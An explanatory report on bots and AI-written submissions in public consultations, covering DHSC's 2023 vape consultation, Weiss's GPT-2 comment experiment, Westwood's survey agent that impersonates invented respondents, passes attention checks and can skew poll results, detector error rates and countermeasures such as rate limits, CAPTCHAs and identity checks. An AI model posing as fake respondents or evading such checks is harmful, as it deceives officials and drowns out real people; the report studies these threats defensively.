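An AI agent that fills in the form in a web browser as a different invented person each time would avoid two of the three signs that DHSC reported in 2023: duplicates and answers that did not fit the page order.

AI is less useful for hiding the third sign, a large number of responses from a few IP addresses. Even well-written responses must reach the department through an internet connection, so the survey's technical records would probably remain the best evidence.

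Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 DHSC's spokesperson said its controls had worked in 2023 and promised to "remain alert to interference of this kind". Maani was more worried about future campaigns, because "what we can't catch, we don't know about". If officials find no bots in a later consultation, they may have received none or missed them all.

### The Idaho experiment

Machine-written comments could already pass as human in October 2019, when Max Weiss ran the experiment mentioned earlier. His program submitted 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* reports that this took just over four days, and that the program's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the website received in a month.

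Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It often wrote nonsense, so he read 2,082 of its comments and kept the best 1,001. Some argued that the plan would create costly paperwork. Others described invented experiences, such as 35 years as a social worker. The website seems to have started blocking the program submitting them only after accepting 897 comments, and the other 104 still got through.

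He then showed a sample of machine-written and human comments to 108 people who had passed a test on more obvious examples. They classified 49.63% correctly, about as well as chance. They recognised 66.67% of the human comments but only 31.11% of the machine-written ones, so they labelled roughly two-thirds of each kind as human.

These were paid online workers who spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, so officials who took longer might do better. But language models have improved a great deal since 2019, and people's ability to recognise their writing does not seem to have kept up. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a recent study in which people recognised 67% of human-written texts and as few as 32% of those written by language models, almost the same figures as Weiss's.

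Weiss had put a tag in every comment so that officials could find it. On the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency that ran it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, about the comments and withdrew all 1,001 with its support. The agency later said it had added safeguards but would not discuss them, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023).

### AI respondents in online surveys

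Weiss's program had to fill in only one text box. DHSC's form was much longer and mostly multiple choice, but AI systems can now complete that kind of form too. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) tested a system he had built around OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini.

For each trial, Westwood gave the system an invented person's details, including age, education, income and home state. The system kept a record of its answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and language models the first five digits of pi. The system typed 17 every time, as did seven of the nine other models Westwood tried.

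The answers also fitted the invented respondents. Those over 65 said they had grown-up children and spent no time at children's sports events. Those with postgraduate degrees correctly named 95.5% of US state capitals, compared with 30% for those who had not finished high school. Westwood also found he could instruct the system to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

The system did leave some traces. It scored 74.8% overall on state capitals, which was unrealistically high for ordinary Americans. It also never agreed with two statements on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, no matter whom it was imitating. Neither pattern would give away a single response, but an analyst might notice them across several thousand. Westwood's pass rate covers only the answers, so it does not show how well the system would avoid detection if officials compared the addresses and arrival times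 of all the responses.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could cause problems for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates them and confuses separate risks. The journal *PNAS* rejected their reply. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, who traced some bot-like answers to people abroad who complete surveys for money and may speak little English.

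Consultations don't pay respondents, so they should attract few people who are after money. In other ways, they are easier targets than commercial surveys. A survey company can require participants to open accounts and can check them over time, whereas anyone who found DHSC's form could fill it in.

### How well do detectors work?

A detector scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. Lowering one of these rates usually raises the other.

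Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on several kinds of writing. Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, were the closest to consultation comments. The short form letters to US agencies that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined had a median of 113 words. Among three commercial detectors, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. Each missed at most 5% of the reviews written by any one AI model. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% of the human reviews. These error rates are slightly optimistic because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the texts on which they tested it.

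The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words, longer than any single comment DHSC's form allowed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught almost every passage an AI model wrote from a simple request, but they missed between 10% and 18% when the model imitated a particular author. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

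Neither test used policy comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a check of 144 comments to the US communications regulator, mostly from companies and interest groups. Pangram classified 131 of them as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. This suggests that AI had not taken over specialist consultations, but the check could not measure Pangram's error rate because nobody knew for certain who or what had written each comment. An AI model wrote the institute's article about the results.

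According to *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), detectors are less reliable on short texts, and false positives disproportionately affect people whose first language is not English. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often flag formulaic human writing as AI-generated. Such detectors are poorly suited to consultations, where many real people adapt a letter from a charity or trade body.

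### Why a low error rate can still exclude many people

Suppose 28,000 real people each write one comment, about as many as DHSC accepted in 2023, and officials discard every comment that a detector flags. If the detector's false positive rate is 2.4%, they will discard 672 real people's comments, however many fake ones arrive. The table assumes that the detector also catches 95% of the fakes.

| Fake comments sent | Fakes discarded | Real people discarded | Real people as a share of all discarded |
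|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 672 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 672 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 672 | 7% |
| 90,000 | 85,500 | 672 | 0.8% |

If as many fakes arrived as in 2023, real responses would be a tiny part of what officials removed. If only 100 fakes arrived, officials would exclude about seven real people for each fake they caught. A better detector, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would still wrongly flag 140 people, more than the number of fakes it caught. Officials cannot know in advance which row of the table will apply.

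DHSC's form would have made this worse because it had 27 comment boxes. If officials checked each box separately and discarded anyone with even one flagged comment, a person who filled in all 27 would have a 48% chance of being excluded at the 2.4% error rate. This assumes that the errors are unrelated, which they probably aren't, since a person's style is similar throughout. Even so, the people who answered most thoroughly would be the most likely to be excluded.

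### Real people who use AI

A detector can also correctly identify AI-written text that came from a genuine respondent. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites one online survey in which 34% of participants said they had used a language model, and an estimate that AI generated roughly 30% of written answers in paid online surveys after ChatGPT's release. People responding to a consultation don't have paid participants' incentive to hurry, but if 34% of 28,000 genuine respondents used AI to write their comments, a perfect detector would flag 9,520 of them.

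Many people use AI only to improve what they have written, and detectors handle such text badly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors caught 98.3% and 95.8% of entirely AI-generated reviews of scientific papers, but all the detectors in the study struggled with reviews that a person had written and AI had polished. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that even minor AI edits to students' own writing increased false positives.

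There are good reasons to accept comments written with AI help. According to an analysis of a bill for the California State Assembly, AI can help people with disabilities and others who find it hard to take part. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an account of giving up cigarettes is still describing a real experience, though a comment from an invented person may look identical. Officials need to know whether the person exists and agreed to what was sent, and they cannot learn that from the text.

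The bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026). It clarifies that AI systems do not count as members of the public in public engagement, which leaves people free to use them as writing aids.

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Consent is central to the best-known recent case. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that describes its advocacy platform as "AI-powered". The regulator usually receives at most a handful of comments on an item. Its board rejected the plan seven to five.

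Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff became suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Those three denials are serious, but five replies are too few to show how common unauthorised emails were. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region, so many of the senders may have been real supporters.

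The regulator never concluded that AI had written the emails, despite GovTech's headline. It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances.

A dispute in Washington State is closer to the UK case because it was also about a count of responses. The state legislature lets people register for or against a bill through an online form and tallies the results. In early 2026, 61,359 people apparently registered against an income tax on millionaires in the state Senate and another 115,028 in the House, KVI reports. The previous record was about 40,000. The Spokesman-Review found no sign that anyone checked the details people entered.

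*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the supposed opponents included dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax, and a state senator whose name appeared twice without her consent. April Berg, who chaired the House finance committee, called the system "easy to manipulate" in the statement *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026).

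The evidence that someone misused people's names is good, but the evidence that they used AI is weaker. Wilson wrote that an AI-backed system appeared to have driven the campaign, and Techdirt's headline, *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026), states this as fact. But a simple script can add names to a tally without AI, just as one could tick boxes on DHSC's form. The impersonation came to light because legislators recognised some of the names. If the sender had invented all of them, there would have been no real people to complain.

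Planning Magazine mentions several smaller cases. San Francisco Bay Area residents reportedly denied making comments submitted in their names on pollution rules, and officials in North Carolina grew suspicious of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline. In the UK, an AI service reportedly lets someone record an objection to housing development, then submits it against every project under review. The objector and the opinion are real, but a planning officer may reasonably give little weight to an objection from someone who has never looked at the plans.

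Some US agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Unless the agencies also contact the senders, they will risk screening out comments from real people who write with AI.

### Later UK consultations on tobacco and vaping

The UK government has asked for views on tobacco and vaping several times since 2023. It issued a call for evidence in late 2025, and the Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH) responded in its *Consultation Response* (2025). In 2026 the government consulted on where to prohibit smoking and vaping in England, and then on packaging and display. ADPH's *Smoke-free, heated tobacco-free, and vape-free places in England* (2026) addresses the first of these 2026 consultations.

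In the October 2026 remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, DHSC's spokesperson did not mention automated responses to any of these. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the journalists had asked about 2023.

Organised campaigning has continued. ASH told its supporters that SaveCigars, an industry-backed campaign, claimed to have generated over 1,700 responses against the packaging proposals, and that vaping groups were running their own campaign. ASH wanted health professionals to respond too. If real people sent the 1,700 responses, they are ordinary campaign responses. But a campaign's own total does not show how many people agreed to take part, and the Californian regulator's experience suggests that officials may struggle to find out afterwards.

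### When AI sorts the comments

Governments also use AI to read what people send them. The UK government's Consult tool, part of a set called Humphrey, sorts written answers into themes for officials to check. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that former US officials warn courts could overturn decisions made this way.

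Sorting tools can handle copied comments easily, because software can group near-identical texts and treat them as one, as Spangher and colleagues did with a collection of 42.3 million US comments. Several thousand comments that make the same argument in different words are harder to reduce to one. A sorting tool would probably put them under the same theme, and officials might then report that many respondents had raised it. The tool would be working as intended, because it is designed to group arguments, not to check whether the writers exist.

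Such a campaign could affect a policy's content as well as its apparent support. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to compare comments with the final text of US rules. Agencies had directly adopted the wording of 10.8% of the comments that the researchers matched to amended provisions, and 26% of those matched to new provisions.

AI-written comments do not yet imitate the public's well. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of it matched points that real people had made. The models wrote in general terms, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Officials looking for specific evidence would therefore find little of value in the typical AI-written comment.

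However, a sender can ask a language model to include personal experiences, and even GPT-2 produced some in Idaho. In 2023, a few thousand false accounts of quitting smoking with disposable vapes would have strengthened the main argument against the ban, and officials could not have told from reading them that they were invented.

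## How can a government protect a consultation?

A government can keep out most crude programs with simple checks on its online form. But a careful sender can get past each of these checks, and the stricter ones also turn away real people. Azzurra Moores of Demos said there were no easy answers, because every barrier to bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part". Bot Mutiny reports that Maani and Gilmore recommended stronger bot screening and explicit questions about conflicts of interest, but noted that technical barriers do not remove the incentive to influence a consultation. A government can also reduce the incentive to cheat by relying less on the percentage of responses that favour each option.

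### Limits and puzzles

A rate limit caps the number of responses that one IP address can send in a given time. It would have hampered the 2023 sender, who used only a few addresses, but anyone can rent dozens. If DHSC had accepted 20 responses a day from each address, the sender could have submitted 1,120 from one address over the 56 days of the consultation. Sending the 17,200 responses that would have reversed the result would have taken 16 addresses, and sending all 90,835 would have taken 82.

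A tighter limit would block more real people. If 20 nurses had already responded from a hospital's network that day, the next one would see an error message and might not try again. Officials could instead accept responses above the limit and mark them for review, which would be fairer to the nurse but give officials more to check.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights, meant to tell people from programs. Regulations.gov uses a version called reCAPTCHA v2, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). Each submission needs a new code, which the visitor gets by passing the test, so a script that only resends a copied message will fail. DHSC did not mention a CAPTCHA in its account of the fraud.

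Senders can pay to get round CAPTCHAs. Some companies employ people to solve them for a few dollars per thousand, so submitting 90,835 responses might cost a few hundred dollars, and AI systems can now recognise the pictures. The puzzles are also a nuisance for most people and a serious obstacle for some blind or dyslexic people, whose views a health department particularly needs.

Government Executive (2024) describes a paper by the policy analyst Mark Febrizio, who argued that the CAPTCHA on Regulations.gov and its registration system for bulk submissions would create a "bottleneck" for anyone with unlimited AI-written comments. He is probably right about comments sent all at once, but a sender who submitted one every few minutes for eight weeks might not be slowed at all.

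### Email and identity checks

DHSC asked for an email address but made it optional. It could have emailed each respondent a link and counted only the responses whose links were clicked. That would defeat a script that makes up addresses. But anyone who owns an internet domain can create thousands of working addresses and have a program click the links. Parliament's petitions website already required email confirmation when it received the fraudulent signatures on the petition for a second EU referendum.

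Email is more useful against impersonation. In the dispute over gas appliances in Southern California, the regulator's executive director received an email thanking him for his "opposition", according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). A message that quotes the response lets the supposed sender disown it. Without such follow-up, most victims never find out, the magazine Canadian Government Executive warned in a guide to bots. But the message reaches them only if the impersonator supplied their real address.

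A stricter option is to make respondents prove who they are, perhaps with GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, which can check a passport or driving licence. This would stop nearly all invented respondents and limit each person to one response, but a campaign could still pay real people to take part. It would also deter teenagers, people without photo ID and anyone who needs anonymity, such as a shop worker whose employer sells vapes to children.

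A reasonable compromise is to let anyone respond but include only people who have confirmed their identity in the percentages. Someone who couldn't do so could still change a minister's mind with a good argument, but 90,000 unconfirmed tick-box answers would not affect the percentages. Leaving out people who can't confirm their identity is unfair to them, but better than barring them from responding.

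Even simple checks need staff. Maani and Gilmore warned that consultations with fewer resources "may be at greater risk of influence", in a passage that Black reproduces. A district council consulting on a cycle lane is unlikely to have anyone who can examine server logs. A central screening service shared by all public bodies would help such a council more than advice would.

### Declarations and duplicates

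DHSC asked respondents about links to the tobacco industry but not the vaping industry, a gap that the researchers' recommendation on conflicts of interest would fill. Such a question can't stop bots, because a program gives whatever answer its operator chooses. It can also miss people an industry has recruited, such as the Australian vapers who used a template. It is mainly useful for organisations, whose reputations could suffer if someone exposed a false answer.

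Officials can also research respondents' links to the tobacco industry themselves. The Scottish Government did not ask about these links when it consulted on its disposable vape regulations in early 2024. Its *Draft Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (Scotland) Regulations 2024 consultation* explains that officials researched the 86 respondents and found 11 with direct links and eight with indirect links. DHSC could not have researched 27,921 respondents this way, but it could have researched the 896 organisations.

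Software can also group responses that have identical or very similar wording. One US agency reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House. Grouping saves reading time and stops officials from mistaking one copied argument for thousands of independent ones. It does little harm to people who used a template, provided officials still report how many sent it. But grouping would not have helped with the automated responses in 2023, which contained no text.

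### What the courts require

English courts have set limits on how officials may treat responses. In 1985, in *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a High Court judge ruled that a council had not consulted properly, particularly with parents, about closing two schools, and overturned its decision to close them. He accepted four tests proposed by the barrister Stephen Sedley. Under these tests, which became the Gunning principles, an authority must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough information, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account.

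The UK Supreme Court endorsed these tests in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey council had consulted on cutting council tax support for poorer residents without mentioning alternatives, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. The court found the consultation unlawful because it left out these alternatives. It did not rely on the split in opinion on the council's first question, where 44% of respondents disagreed and 43% agreed.

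The fourth test requires officials to consider what people have said, but not to follow the majority. It should not prevent them from removing automated responses. The operator of the 2023 bots was entitled to have their opinion considered once, even though the bots submitted 90,835 responses.

The legal risk comes from discarding real people's responses by mistake. Even then, the High Court in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. It would therefore rarely overturn a decision over a few wrongly discarded responses, especially if other people had made the same points. A department would be in a much weaker position if it discarded thousands of real people's responses because they were form letters or because a detector flagged them as AI-written.

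### The 3,352 emails about assisted dying

A Scottish dispute shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as a response. In September 2021 Liam McArthur, a member of the Scottish Parliament, opened a consultation on a bill to let terminally ill adults choose an assisted death. On one day his office received 3,352 emails opposing the bill, all from one address belonging to the campaign group Right to Life. The group had copied each email to a different address, apparently that of an individual supporter.

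In the Scottish Parliament's *Proposed Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill*, officials summarised the campaign's arguments but left the emails out of the main figures. They gave two reasons: the emails came from one address, and their wording was identical or very similar. In a footnote, they also showed how the emails would have changed the result:

| | Without the emails | With the emails |
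|---|---|---|
| Total responses | 14,038 | 17,390 |
| Fully supportive | 76% | 61.5% |
| Fully opposed | 21% | 36.4% |

Care Not Killing, which opposed the bill, objected in *Scottish consultation summary published* that the 76% came "only after they had discounted 3,352 responses". The Consultation Institute's *Is it ever OK to remove 3,352 responses from a consultation* argues that officials treated organised opponents differently from everyone else. It quotes a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, who said in a case about Welsh schools that objections should not get "lesser weight because they originate in an organised manner". The institute accepts that summarising the emails was much better than ignoring them, but complains that officials did not say whether anyone had read them all.

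The officials also had a fair point, since nobody had verified the emails and one person could have sent several. But they applied their rule about wording inconsistently. They counted other identical or nearly identical responses, from both sides, because they could not clearly attribute them to a campaign. Two people could therefore have sent the same words and been treated differently because one pasted them into the online form and the other let Right to Life send an email.

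Some Right to Life supporters who sent emails had also started the online form through a page the group had set up. Officials discounted those forms, partly to avoid duplicating the emails, but then did not count the emails either. These people therefore seem to have been missing from the main figures.

McArthur's office could have written to all 3,352 supporters and counted those who confirmed, because the emails included what appeared to be the supporters' own addresses. Some genuine supporters would not have replied, but the office would have had evidence that those who did reply existed. DHSC could have done this in 2023 only if the bots had supplied working email addresses, and it has not said whether they did.

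The word "bot" can obscure this difference. Friends at the End's *Assisted Dying for the Terminally Ill (Scotland) Bill* alleges that "right to life" groups used a bot to send thousands of identical objections to an earlier bill. The group campaigns for assisted dying, so it is not neutral. A tool that sends letters for consenting supporters could look exactly like such a bot, but officials should treat those letters as coming from people.

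### The complaint by Scottish retailers

The Scottish Grocers' Federation (SGF), a genuine trade body for convenience stores, objected when ministers announced in January 2024 that they had not considered the views of anyone with tobacco links. Its chief executive, Pete Cheema, said that governments had "expunged" retailers' views from the records (Scottish Grocer, *SGF slams snub on vape ban*, 2024). He argued that selling tobacco made his members' concerns more valid, because they would have to enforce the rules in their shops and deal with angry customers.

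DHSC summarised the 307 responses and disregarded them only when it decided on the policy, as it understood Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty to require. "Expunged" was therefore an exaggeration, and SLR's *Views of convenience retailers ‘omitted’ from vaping and tobacco consultation* makes a similar one when it reports that the government had "removed" them. Removing all 307 from the percentages would have made little difference, since they were 1.1% of the accepted responses.

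Cheema's complaint is stronger as an objection to losing evidence. The Scottish Government's definition of an indirect link covers any retailer that sells tobacco, which includes almost every corner shop. The government classed the SGF's link as direct, a category for bodies that receive tobacco funding or have tobacco companies as members. A shopkeeper with an interest in selling disposables may still know more than officials in Whitehall about how teenagers get them. Ministers did hear some of the retailers' points, because many respondents without declared links also warned about illegal sales and poor enforcement.

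The rule also gives people a reason to hide their tobacco links, because ministers would ignore anyone who declared one. Ministers could instead give no weight to the preferences of people with such links, but still consider any factual claims they make that officials can check. That would arguably fit better with the duty to consider responses conscientiously, because a treaty does not by itself override that duty in UK law. The retailers' complaint does not seem to have reached a court.

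DHSC removed the automated responses because it found no people behind them, which is a fact that a department can establish from technical records. Ministers disregarded the retailers' responses because of who sent them, which is a political and legal choice rather than a technical finding. If a department lists both groups under a heading such as "excluded responses", people may suspect that it removes whatever it dislikes.

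### Relying less on the count

The two Scottish disputes were partly about percentages, and a government could avoid much of this trouble by giving percentages less weight. The Scottish Parliament warned in its summary that "the best arguments may not be those that obtain majority support". If officials had looked only for reasons and evidence, the 90,835 automated responses would not have helped their sender, because they contained neither.

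Reading responses for their reasons takes longer than counting ticked boxes, and the UK government hopes AI can help. According to DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), the Consult tool found nearly the same themes in a Scottish Government consultation as experts did, and the government wants such tools to save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year.

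A department can commission a poll to learn what the public thinks. The pollster chooses whom to ask, so one sender cannot submit 90,000 responses, and adjusts the results to match the population. A well-designed poll of 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the true figure. Online polls are also vulnerable to fake participants, as Westwood's experiment suggests, but pollsters can check their panel members over time.

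A poll is a poor way to hear from small groups. Roughly one in 11 adults in Great Britain vaped in 2023, and 31% of adult vapers mainly used disposables, so a poll of 1,000 adults would have included about 28 of these users, whom the ban would affect most. A consultation can reach far more of them and let them explain how they gave up smoking.

Polls also record quick answers to questions that people may never have considered. A citizens' panel gives them time to think. Organisers choose members by lottery to reflect the population, and members hear from experts and discuss the evidence before making recommendations. Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees commissioned, brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020. Bots cannot easily join such a meeting, but it is slow and expensive, and the organisers' choice of experts can influence the result. A panel would make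 sense for a question as large as the new age of sale for tobacco, but probably not for setting a shopkeeper's fine.

Consultation figures carry political weight regardless of the guidance. Humanists UK's *Scottish Parliament consultation shows strong support for assisted dying* (2022) called the 78% total support "a strong encouragement for MSPs to vote in favour". The Herald used later consultation figures to report that "public opinion" was almost evenly split. DHSC itself cited "widespread support" for banning disposable vapes.

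Preferences can also matter in their own right. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, argues that officials should not dismiss comments that only express a view, because US law invites people to submit "views" as well as data and arguments. Without the percentages the UK government published, readers would not have known that most respondents opposed its plans for vape flavours.

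But the assisted dying bill also shows that such percentages can be a poor guide to public opinion. Friends at the End reports that 93% of the 7,122 detailed replies to a later parliamentary call for views opposed changing the law, and that 73% of the replies came from outside Scotland. Different people probably responded, since opinion in Scotland is unlikely to have moved from 76% in favour to 93% against in about three years. Departments could keep publishing the percentages but put a representative poll beside them, so that readers could see when the two differed.

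### The American recommendation

The United States has more experience with this problem. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. It recommends that agencies use software to find duplicates. It also suggests that campaigns submit one comment with many signatures, which would show how many people supported the comment without making officials read the same letter repeatedly. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) adds that agencies should tell the public which kinds of comment would be most useful.

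Campaigners worried that the advice would group genuine supporters with fraudsters. Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* welcomed the attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but raised the concern that ACUS would still portray mass comments as a disruption.

Members of Congress have tried to turn similar ideas into law. A 2024 bill would have had agencies publish one representative copy of each mass comment. The Environmental Protection Agency has done this for years without much loss of openness, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024). A bill before the US House of Representatives (2026) would have agencies label mass comments in a form that people and software could read, and adopt policies on computer-generated comments.

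These measures suit a system based on written comments. US agencies must respond to the substance of a comment whoever submitted it, so a good argument from a machine may still count. DHSC's problem was with tick-box answers, and labelling or grouping them would not have corrected its percentages. The American advice on false attribution would be more useful in the UK, where the government's Consultation Principles do not mention impersonation or automated responses.

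The UK government had apparently issued no new guidance on the subject by early December 2026. DHSC told reporters that it always has "robust controls" against manipulation, according to Black, but it announced no new ones.

### What to publish about removed responses

The Court of Appeal has said that a consulting authority "is not required to publicise every submission it receives", in a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted with approval in the Haringey case. But DHSC could have revealed much more in January 2024. It could have stated which question the bots answered and which side they took, and given the results with and without them, as the Scottish officials did with the emails. This would have carried no risk, because the sender already knew what the program had answered.

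The Scottish Government went further. It disregarded tobacco-linked responses, but published those it had permission to publish and listed the other organisations in an annex. Readers can therefore see what the Scottish Grocers' Federation said and judge whether ministers should have considered it.

Publishing responses also helps outsiders test accusations of fraud. The Critic, a British magazine, ran an opinion piece about an EU consultation on taxing vapes, apparently the one in which Impact Unfiltered had judged about half the contributions to be automated. Journalists at Clearing the Air, a website about harm reduction, analysed the published responses and found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. This is not conclusive, because a language model can vary its wording and a sender can spread out submissions. But both sides could examine the same responses, which is impossible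 with the UK consultation.

Besides keeping its exact detection thresholds private, a department should wait until the consultation closes before telling people that it has excluded their responses. If it sent notices earlier, someone submitting automated responses could try a few, see which ones were excluded and adjust the program. Real people who were notified after the close could still ask officials to restore their responses before ministers made a decision.
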